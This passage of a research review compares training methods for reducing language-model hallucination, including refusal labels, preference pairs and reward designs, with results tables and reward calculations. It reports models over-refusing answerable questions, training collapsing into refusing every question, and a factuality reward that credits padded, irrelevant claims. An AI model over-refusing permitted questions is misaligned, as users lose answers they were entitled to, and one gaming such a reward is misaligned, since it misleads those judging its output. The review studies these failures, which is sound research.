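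## Short questions: labels, pairs and rewards compared directly

Short factual questions have gold answers, so researchers can train the same model on the same questions with refusal labels, preference pairs or rewards, then count the questions it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 did this. In all four, the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. How often a model should decline depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

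### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining scores 0, so declining is never the best choice as long as some answer might be right. The same reasoning applies to a training reward with these values. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement.

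A penalty for wrong answers changes the best choice. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the test therefore needs a penalty of

c = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer therefore favour answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If "Canberra" has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. At 45%, the expected reward is −0.1, so declining is better.

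Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. Otherwise no single model can be best for every user, because users differ in how much a wrong answer harms them. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also attributes hallucination to both next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluation.

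Their account of pretraining explains why a model has to guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should give a false answer to at least about 20% of birthday questions. OpenAI adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. But a model needs some estimate of p to decline at the right times, and the four studies differ mainly in how they train it to make that estimate.

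### Labels and pairs made from the same questions

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the first of the four comparisons in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They asked Llama-2-7b-chat every TriviaQA training question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten replies contained the gold answer. The training target for a known question was one of the model's own correct replies, and for any other question it was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

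Under this strict rule, a question the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of counting as known. The chance reaches 50% when the model is right about 93% of the time. The labels therefore correspond to a confidence threshold of about 0.93, or a penalty of about 14 points for a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues used these data in five ways:

- **SFT** trains the model directly on the targets.
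- **DPO** begins with SFT on half the data. The resulting model then answers the other half, which supplies the pairs. On known questions, a correct answer is preferred to a refusal. On unknown ones, a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer.
- **Best-of-ten** trains a reward model on the same pairs. For each test question, it returns the highest-scoring of ten samples from the SFT model.
- **PPO** uses that reward model to train the policy on its own samples.
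- **Relabelling** combines datasets made with different thresholds and puts a matching confidence level in each prompt, then trains by SFT. Users can then ask for cautious or bold answers without retraining the model.

The main measure is the truthful rate, which counts correct answers plus refusals on questions labelled unknown. Refusing a known question lowers the rate as much as answering it wrongly. All figures in the table are percentages of all questions.

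| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: rightly declined | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: rightly declined | Natural Questions: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt allowing "I don't know" | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
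| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |

On TriviaQA, the SFT model answered only 6% of the questions wrongly, but it refused 19% that it was supposed to know. DPO corrected much of this over-refusal. Its preference pairs for known questions mark the refusal as the rejected answer, so training directly discourages refusing them, whereas SFT has no examples of refusals marked as wrong. Compared with SFT, DPO raised the share of correct answers by 10.7 points but lowered correct refusals by 7.6 points, for a net gain of about three points in the truthful rate.

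On Natural Questions, DPO again increased right answers (by 5.0 points) but reduced correct refusals by more (8.4 points), so SFT scored higher overall. Cheng and colleagues explain that preference training encourages the model to answer more questions. That helps less on a harder test such as Natural Questions, where only 25% of the questions counted as known under the ten-out-of-ten rule, compared with 45% on TriviaQA.

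This difference is enough to account for the reversal. On TriviaQA, DPO's gain in right answers equals 24% of the known questions, and its loss of correct refusals equals 14% of the unknown ones. If the same rates held on Natural Questions, DPO would gain 0.25 × 24 = 6 points and lose 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. At these rates, DPO has the higher truthful rate only when the model knows more than about 37% of the questions. (The calculation is approximate, because some right answers are to questions labelled unknown.)

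DPO's lead on TriviaQA also depended on adding an SFT term with a weight of just 0.01. Without it, the truthful rate was 66.14%, slightly below the rate with the prompt alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model sometimes failing to reproduce the refusal sentence that the scoring program checked for.

Llama-2-7b-chat did worse when it learned from labels made for other models. Its truthful rate after SFT fell from 74.75% to 69.00% with labels made for a Mistral model, and to 61.92% with labels made for Baichuan2-7B. With the Baichuan2-7B labels, it answered only 8.85% of the questions correctly. The drop came partly from the larger number of refusals in those datasets.

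### RLKF: pairs that depend on the model's record

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used a more lenient rule. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), samples several answers to each question and builds one of three kinds of pair:

- If every answer is right, a right answer is preferred to a refusal.
- If some are right, a right answer is preferred to a wrong one.
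- If none is right, a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer.

When a question has no gold answer, Xu and colleagues use agreement among the samples to decide whether answering or refusing is preferred. They train a reward model on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and then on these pairs, and finally use it to train the policy with PPO.

On TriviaQA, RLKF reduced Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers from 38.8% to 18.1% and its right answers from 58.9% to 50.1%. It therefore removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a seventh of the right ones. Cheng and colleagues labelled 45.05% of their TriviaQA test questions as known, counting only those that the same model got right ten times out of ten. Given the model's starting accuracy of 58.9%, the loss of right answers from SFT was probably larger than the gap between 45.05% and 28.57%.

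Xu and colleagues also tried PPO with direct rewards of +1, 0 and −1. On arithmetic problems, this gave 27.6% right and 32.4% wrong answers, compared with 31.9% and 11.9% for RLKF. SFT on the preferred answers got 52.4% right on the same kind of arithmetic, but on GSM8K's word problems the model declined about 80% of the questions and answered only 4.7% correctly.

### TruthRL: three rewards and on-policy training

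The same three rewards did much better in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which combines them with GRPO. When one of GRPO's groups of sampled answers contains only wrong answers and refusals, training can still favour the refusals because the three-valued reward scores them higher. A right-or-wrong reward would give every answer in that group the same value.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of questions that come with web pages, and let the model write out its reasoning before answering. They tested it on CRAG, Natural Questions and two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, declined to answer and answered wrongly, averaged over the four tests.

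| Training | With retrieved passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1 | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 |
| SFT on gold answers | 41.1 / 0 / 58.9 | 24.8 / 0 / 75.2 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 / 11.1 / 48.8 | 19.9 / 46.6 / 33.5 |
| RLKF | 37.0 / 27.6 / 35.4 | 24.9 / 40.4 / 34.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 36.7 / 0 / 63.3 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 |

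When the model was given passages, TruthRL increased right answers and cut wrong ones by about two thirds. Without passages, it cut wrong answers by more than half and kept nearly all the right ones. The right-or-wrong reward produced the largest number of right answers but almost eliminated refusals, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

TruthRL also did better than DPO, which trains on preference pairs. In the tests with passages, DPO gave 41.0% right and 51.1% wrong answers. Repeating DPO with fresh samples improved this to 44.3% right and 31.7% wrong in the third round, but the fourth round was worse. The best DPO round had nearly the same share of right answers as TruthRL but many more wrong ones.

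The rule for building pairs may explain part of this gap. In the DPO data, a refusal was preferred only if none of 256 sampled answers was right. The model therefore received no pair favouring refusal on a question that it got right once in 100 attempts, whereas the three-valued reward favours declining such a question. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of on-policy training from the effect of this difference in thresholds. The same 256-sample rule decided which questions got refusal labels in the version of R-Tuning used in this comparison.

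Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns a. If the model's chance of being correct is p, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, or equivalently when p > (1 + a) / 2. Raising a should therefore make the model decline more often, and the results on CRAG follow that order.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
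|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a neutral reward is best, but they score models by right minus wrong answers, which uses the same values as the neutral reward. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the model trained with a +0.5 reward scores higher (3.1 against −1.6).

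### The same methods on closed-book questions

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KARL* that a fixed three-valued reward makes models decline too often. They trained two models with six methods, including their own, on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. The models answered from memory, without retrieved passages or written reasoning. They tested the models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, declined and answered wrongly.

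| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| SFT on gold answers | 40.0 / 0 / 60.0 | 70.2 / 0 / 29.8 | 53.4 / 0 / 46.6 | 77.6 / 0 / 22.4 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| DPO on RLKF pairs | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 57.6 / 23.2 / 19.2 | 43.3 / 27.6 / 29.1 | 54.9 / 5.2 / 39.9 |
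| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 49.7 / 17.0 / 33.3 | 43.2 / 21.8 / 35.0 | 88.0 / 0.9 / 11.1 |
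| SFT on gold answers | 30.1 / 0 / 69.9 | 60.3 / 0 / 39.7 | 49.4 / 0 / 50.6 | 87.0 / 0 / 13.0 |
| R-Tuning | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 | 35.4 / 60.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 75.2 / 2.1 | 52.6 / 45.0 / 2.4 |
| DPO on RLKF pairs | 24.9 / 43.2 / 31.9 | 41.7 / 1.7 / 56.6 | 35.3 / 7.0 / 57.7 | 85.1 / 4.2 / 10.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 | 64.2 / 0 / 35.8 | 60.7 / 0 / 39.3 | 87.6 / 0 / 12.4 |
| Three-valued reward | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 39.2 / 52.2 / 8.6 | 25.2 / 67.8 / 7.0 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 |
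| KARL | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 51.7 / 30.9 / 17.4 | 43.0 / 35.2 / 21.8 | 87.2 / 2.3 / 10.5 |

R-Tuning did worst on ARC-Challenge, where Llama declined 87.8% of the questions. It had answered 81.7% correctly before training, so it over-refused on at least 69% of the questions. Training on refusal labels from open questions had taught it to decline multiple-choice questions that it could answer. In TruthRL's experiments, Llama similarly declined 91.3% of GSM8K's mathematics problems after R-Tuning on CRAG, although it had solved 83.0% before.

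Training with DPO on the preference pairs also transferred badly, but in a different way. Qwen almost stopped declining TriviaQA questions, and its wrong answers rose from 33.3% to 56.6%. This is evidence only against DPO on those pairs, because the original RLKF trained a reward model and used PPO.

The three-valued reward reduced the share of right answers far more in Gao and colleagues' experiments than in Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiments. On Natural Questions without passages, Wei and colleagues found that Llama's share hardly changed (43.9% before, 43.8% after) and Qwen's fell from 27.7% to 23.5%. Gao and colleagues found that Llama's fell from 38.7% to 34.9% and Qwen's from 23.0% to 11.9%. The two studies used different training questions, and Gao and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, while Wei and colleagues allowed 2,048 for reasoning and answer together. Neither study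 tested which difference mattered, so the large losses may be specific to training without written reasoning.

### What the reliability score rewards

Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score taken from Xu and colleagues. If T, U and F are the shares of right, declined and wrong answers, the score is

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U · T

For KARL with Llama on Natural Questions, this gives 0.594 × 0.833 + 0.406 × 0.427 = 0.495 + 0.173 = 0.668, or 66.8%. The three-valued reward scores 59.8% and R-Tuning 49.3%.

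Because the shares of correct answers (T), refusals (U) and wrong answers add up to 1, the formula for the score simplifies to T + U(1 − U). Refusals therefore add most when the model declines half the questions. Beyond that, more refusals lower the score, even if they all replace wrong answers. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly, declines 50% and gets 30% wrong scores 45%. If it also declined the 30% it got wrong, it would give no false answers, but its score would fall to 36%.

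This matters for Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scores 51.3% and the three-valued reward 26.0%, but the three-valued reward is higher on right minus wrong (6.8 against 2.1). KARL leads on right minus wrong in the other seven comparisons. It also leads on reliability in seven of eight, all except Qwen on ARC-Challenge (89.4% against 91.1%), although the paper describes KARL as highest on every dataset and model.

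### How training can end in constant refusal

Under the three-valued reward, a model that declines every question scores 0. Untrained Llama's average reward on Natural Questions was 0.387 − 0.553 = −0.17, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. Selective refusal scores higher still, but the model has to learn which questions to decline, while declining all of them takes only one general change.

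GRPO strengthens refusals in any group where wrong answers outnumber right ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and eight samples contain one right answer, one refusal and six wrong answers. The average reward is (1 + 0 − 6) / 8 = −0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.70. The refusal's advantage is therefore 0.625 / 0.70 = +0.90, so training makes refusal more likely even though one answer was right. Wei and colleagues say that groups with a right answer discourage refusals, and refusals in such groups did become rarer in their run. By the formula, though, a refusal gets a negative advantage only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

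Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, the most common groups affecting refusal contained only wrong answers and refusals. In these groups, refusals always have a positive advantage. As the model refuses more often, it produces fewer right answers to learn from. Once all eight samples are refusals, every reward and every advantage is 0, so training can no longer change the model's behaviour. With a batch size of 64, Llama soon refused every question. With larger batches, its accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely.

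TruthRL's main runs may have avoided this partly because of where the model started. Before training, Llama with passages gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so declining everything would have lowered its reward. But when Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based checker, Llama declined 96.4% of the questions and got none right. A rule-based checker can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, so answering earns less reward than it should.

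### KARL's changing reward and two stages

KARL sets the reward for declining separately for each group:

| Group of eight samples | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | +1 | −1 |

The test for whether the model can answer a question is therefore repeated as its abilities change, whereas R-Tuning fixes its labels before training. Wei and colleagues tried giving refusals a reward of +1 on questions the model failed in the 256-sample test, but this lowered TruthRL's average score for right minus wrong answers from 25.6 to 23.2. They attributed the drop to using a fixed test, which doesn't account for what the model learns during training.

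KARL's reward also lowers the confidence needed to answer. Suppose the other seven samples all attempt the question, each with probability p of being right. Declining earns +1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1, compared with 2p − 1 for answering. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, answering is better when p exceeds about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the three-valued reward. This alone would make a KARL model give more answers, both right and wrong.

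KARL's reward doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself, because groups without a right answer still push the model towards declining. Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On these questions, a group of only wrong answers and refusals has no effect, so the model can improve its answers without being pushed to decline. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps some refusals in the samples. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, and the model learns to decline many of the questions it still gets wrong.

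The following results are for Llama on Natural Questions.

| Version | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

In the last version, the model had stopped refusing to answer by the end of the first stage. The second stage could not restore refusals because GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model samples.

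The method's results also depend on the number of samples and the choice of training questions. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time has a 17% chance of producing no right answer in eight samples, but a 41% chance in four. With four samples per question, KARL's right answers fell to 32.2%. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it declined just 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

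The choice between KARL's reward and the three-valued reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 Natural Questions items, the Llama model trained with KARL's reward gives 7.8 more right answers than the one trained with the three-valued reward, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. KARL's reward is therefore better for Llama if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, KARL's reward gives 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so the limit is 0.75 times.

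## Five factuality methods retrained and compared on one benchmark

Published gains from factuality training are hard to compare, because each study used its own base model, training data, judge and metric. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent retraining of five methods. They first trained each method in conditions close to the original ones, then trained all five on a single model and gave them the same tests. FLAME and FactAlign train offline, while the other three methods train on-policy:

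- KnowRL, from *KnowRL* (2025), uses GRPO to train a reasoning model, with a reward for the final answer and partial credit for supported facts in the written reasoning when that answer is wrong.
- FactGRPO is the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, in which Chen and colleagues rewarded long answers mainly for their supported claims.
- FAITH, from *FAITH* (2026), estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows the answer to a question, writes that estimate into the prompt in words, and trains the model with PPO.

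### Results in the original set-ups

| Method and measure | Published | Retrained or retested |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: precision on biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME: lead in precision over ordinary SFT and DPO | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against ordinary SFT and DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100, Gemma-2B after three rounds | +24.8 | −2.64 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
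| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: average gain in precision from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

All four retrained 70-billion-parameter models, including FLAME, scored higher on biographies than their published counterparts, so the scoring itself probably differed. FLAME's lead over ordinary training is more informative than its score, and that lead was about half the published size. Its lead over ordinary SFT alone was only 0.3 points, compared with 3.2 in the original.

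The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold. The loss began in the SFT stage, where the win rate was 19.3% for FLAME and 26.1% for ordinary SFT. In the original study, FLAME was slightly ahead at this stage. Lin and colleagues did not release their reward models, and their judge model is no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for both. With only one run, they could not tell how much of the gap the substitutes caused.

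FactAlign raised F1@100 for one model and lowered it for another. The checkpoint that Huang and Chen released scored 2.68 points higher than the Llama-3-8B model it was built from, with a 95% interval of 1.28 to 4.15. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The retrained Gemma-2B model lost 2.64 points. That run left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had already found that without those data their method gained nothing in the first round. The loss therefore confirms that FactAlign needs the data, but the run did not test the complete method.

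KnowRL's score in the table leaves out declined questions. The released checkpoint declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2% before training, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the score rose mechanically because the model attempted so few questions. But the same figures imply that wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, a large reduction in hallucination by the definition used for short questions.

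KnowRL's reward explains this behaviour. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 1. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of 3p − 1, which exceeds the reward for declining only when p is above two thirds. A model that gets 2% of SimpleQA questions right should decline nearly all of them. The same incentive makes training fragile. Four retraining runs either skipped the initial SFT stage or used the released learning rate, which is ten times the one in the paper, and ended with the model declining 97% to 100% of the training questions. With the SFT stage and the paper's learning rate, it declined 0.2%.

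Amatya and colleagues could run FactGRPO for only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. Precision rose slightly on biographies and by 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval. The number of supported claims fell on both, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported gains in both precision and detail. This run was too short to show whether full training would reproduce those gains.

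The FAITH model never learned to decline questions. Its estimator classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset, yet the model answered practically all of them. The retrained version lacked FAITH's last stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text and accounts for most of the published gain of about ten points. *FAITH* reports that describing the model's knowledge in words works better than giving it a numerical uncertainty score, but in the retraining, leaving out the description gave slightly better results than including it.

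### One model, four tests

To compare the methods, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore scored the long ones. The first table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

| Training | SimpleQA (1,000 questions) | TruthfulQA (817 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 81.2 / 15.4 | 41.6 / 10.8 / 47.6 |
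| FLAME | 3.2 / 85.1 / 11.7 | 42.4 / 10.8 / 46.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 81.3 / 15.5 | 43.5 / 11.1 / 45.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 82.2 / 14.6 | 40.3 / 12.4 / 47.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 41.4 / 53.4 | 23.1 / 36.8 / 40.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 0.0 / 95.1 | 17.0 / 2.9 / 80.1 |

No method improved accuracy significantly on either test, and on TruthfulQA FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25. The number of wrong answers changed more than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO more than tripled it and FAITH raised it sixfold. FactGRPO still has the highest F-score on SimpleQA, because that metric gives little credit for declining to answer.

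FLAME, by contrast, reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA from 154 to 117, while right answers fell only from 34 to 32. The drop in wrong answers is about 2.4 standard errors if the two models' answers are treated as independent, so it is probably real. The drop came from the SFT stage, after which the model gave 111 wrong answers, and DPO didn't reduce them further.

The base model, Llama, left little room for improvement because it already declined four out of five SimpleQA questions before factuality training. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found Llama cautious. On questions about concepts that don't exist, Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 33.9% for a Mistral model and 73.3% for Gemma 3. Training a model to decline might therefore improve Gemma more than it improved Llama here.

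The next table covers long answers. Precision is the average over answers, and an answer without any claims counts as zero.

| Training | Biographies: supported / unsupported claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported / unsupported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 / 15.6 | 35.1% | 19.9 / 9.5 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 12.9 | 33.8% | 18.2 / 8.4 | 62.1% |
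| FactAlign | 11.7 / 15.4 | 34.3% | 18.1 / 10.0 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 18.5 | 28.1% | 20.8 / 12.3 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 15.3 | 34.2% | 17.6 / 7.8 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.2 | 37.4% | 0.1 / 0.0 | 10.1% |

None of the gains in precision was statistically significant, but KnowRL's loss on biographies was. Two improvements became significant when Amatya and colleagues discounted claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. FAITH's precision on biographies then exceeded the untrained model's by nine points, but only because it answered in a few words and made an average of about half a claim per biography. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 0.342, up from the untrained model's 0.325, a small gain but the only meaningful one in the common comparison.

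### Rewards for length, format and brevity

Amatya and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to rewards that measure something other than factuality. FactGRPO's main reward is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with fourteen claims, all supported, scores 14/15, or about 0.93. "I don't know" makes no claims, so it scores 0.

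The formula doesn't measure whether the claims are about the subject. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93. A second term in the reward is meant to prevent this by having a judge model compare each answer with a reference, but it adds at most 0.1. Retraining with that term made no measurable difference.

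The reward can clearly be exploited, but there is less evidence that training led the model to exploit it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, which is at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote full-length answers. Its average reward also hardly rose over the 400 steps. Llama seems to have padded its answers before this training.

FAITH has the opposite problem because its SFT targets are short gold answers and its reward model accepts a reply that forms only part of the gold answer. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during SFT and stayed there. KnowRL's reward also suits questions with a gold answer. On open-ended prompts, the model never produced the tags that the format reward requires, and the fact-checker searched Wikipedia by article title, which an ordinary question doesn't supply.

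Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than the FLAME model's. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored the FLAME model's answers higher than the untrained model's, although the benchmark results did not show that the FLAME model's answers were better.

### What supervised fine-tuning had already settled

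Four of the methods begin with their own SFT stage, and nearly all the change came from that stage. The later preference or reinforcement learning stage changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. None of these differences was significant. For instance, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6% after SFT. Reinforcement learning then corrected 38 wrong answers and made 42 correct answers wrong.

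Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT determines the form and length of the answers, so the later stage can change little that the metrics measure. Short training runs with small adapters could produce the same pattern, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also conclude that the choice between on-policy and offline training matters little. The evidence for this is weak, since the methods also differ in their rewards and data, and neither kind of training had much effect after SFT. This evidence doesn't outweigh the direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which GRPO did better than DPO after the same SFT stage.

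### How much the scores depend on the scoring

Amatya and colleagues then kept the models fixed and changed the way they scored the answers.

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Discount claims that are irrelevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact (full-length answers) |
| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, not web search | The untrained model's precision falls from 35% to 14% |
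| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open judge model | Up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA change |
| Leave out answers without claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |
| Extract the claims a second time | Fewer than half of the answers yield the same list |

A change to the evaluation that shifts all the models' scores equally does not affect a comparison between them. The open judge graded TruthfulQA more leniently, but FactGRPO and FAITH remained far behind the other models. Changes that reorder the models are more serious. With Wikipedia as the evidence, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it in precision on biographies, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. When K was raised from 20 to 23, FactGRPO's only gain in F1@K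 was no longer significant. Whether FactGRPO improved on the untrained model therefore depends on the choice of evidence and of K, and neither has an agreed standard.

Two of the researchers also labelled by hand whether the web evidence supported each of 300 claims, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so VeriScore rejects many claims that the evidence supports. If those rates held for all the biographies, about 62% of the untrained model's claims would be supported, rather than the measured 43%.

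The relevance filter made a similar mistake. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The precision drops in the first row of the table are therefore upper limits.

### Limits of the comparison

The study trained each method once, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs. It also used smaller training budgets than the original papers, and it trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. All the results in the comparison come from one 8-billion-parameter model and four English test sets.

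SimpleQA was too hard for this model to reveal modest gains in knowledge. Even an increase of about half, from 34 right answers with the untrained model to 52 with FactGRPO, was not statistically significant. The long-answer tests were more sensitive. They detected a difference of 0.017 in F1@20, so they could have detected gains close to the size of the published ones.

The comparison also departed from FLAME's central idea, because the model being trained did not write its own SFT targets. Amatya and colleagues reused targets that Llama-2-70B had written for their earlier experiment. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on another model's answers could introduce the unfamiliar facts that FLAME is designed to avoid. KnowRL was also tested outside its original setting, which used models already trained to reason at length.

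### Which earlier results are now in doubt

The retraining most clearly weakens FLAME's claim to improve factuality without reducing helpfulness. FLAME still improved factuality at 70 billion parameters, but by about half as much as originally reported. FactAlign's released checkpoint also still showed a gain, though nobody has independently repeated the full training. The large gains reported for FactGRPO are neither confirmed nor refuted, because the retraining covered only a tenth of the original training. The results give reason to doubt that the benefits of any of the five methods carry over easily to a different base model.

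The study did not test R-Tuning, F-DPO, the capped DPO loss, BCO, FactTune, SPIN, the contradiction-based binary reward, BALTO, TruthRL or KARL. It tested KTO only as part of FactAlign, so it also doesn't change the results for KTO on ordinary feedback. It doesn't affect the theorems about DPO, KTO and BCO, because none of them concerns factual precision.

Its findings about metrics also apply to the evaluations of FactTune and the contradiction-based reward. Both used FActScore, which likewise credits supported claims whether or not they are relevant. Human raters confirmed FactTune's improvement on biographies, so that result is more reliable than one based only on an automatic score. For short questions, the counts of right, wrong and declined answers don't depend on claim extraction or K, though they still depend on the judge.

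### How current benchmarks charge for wrong answers

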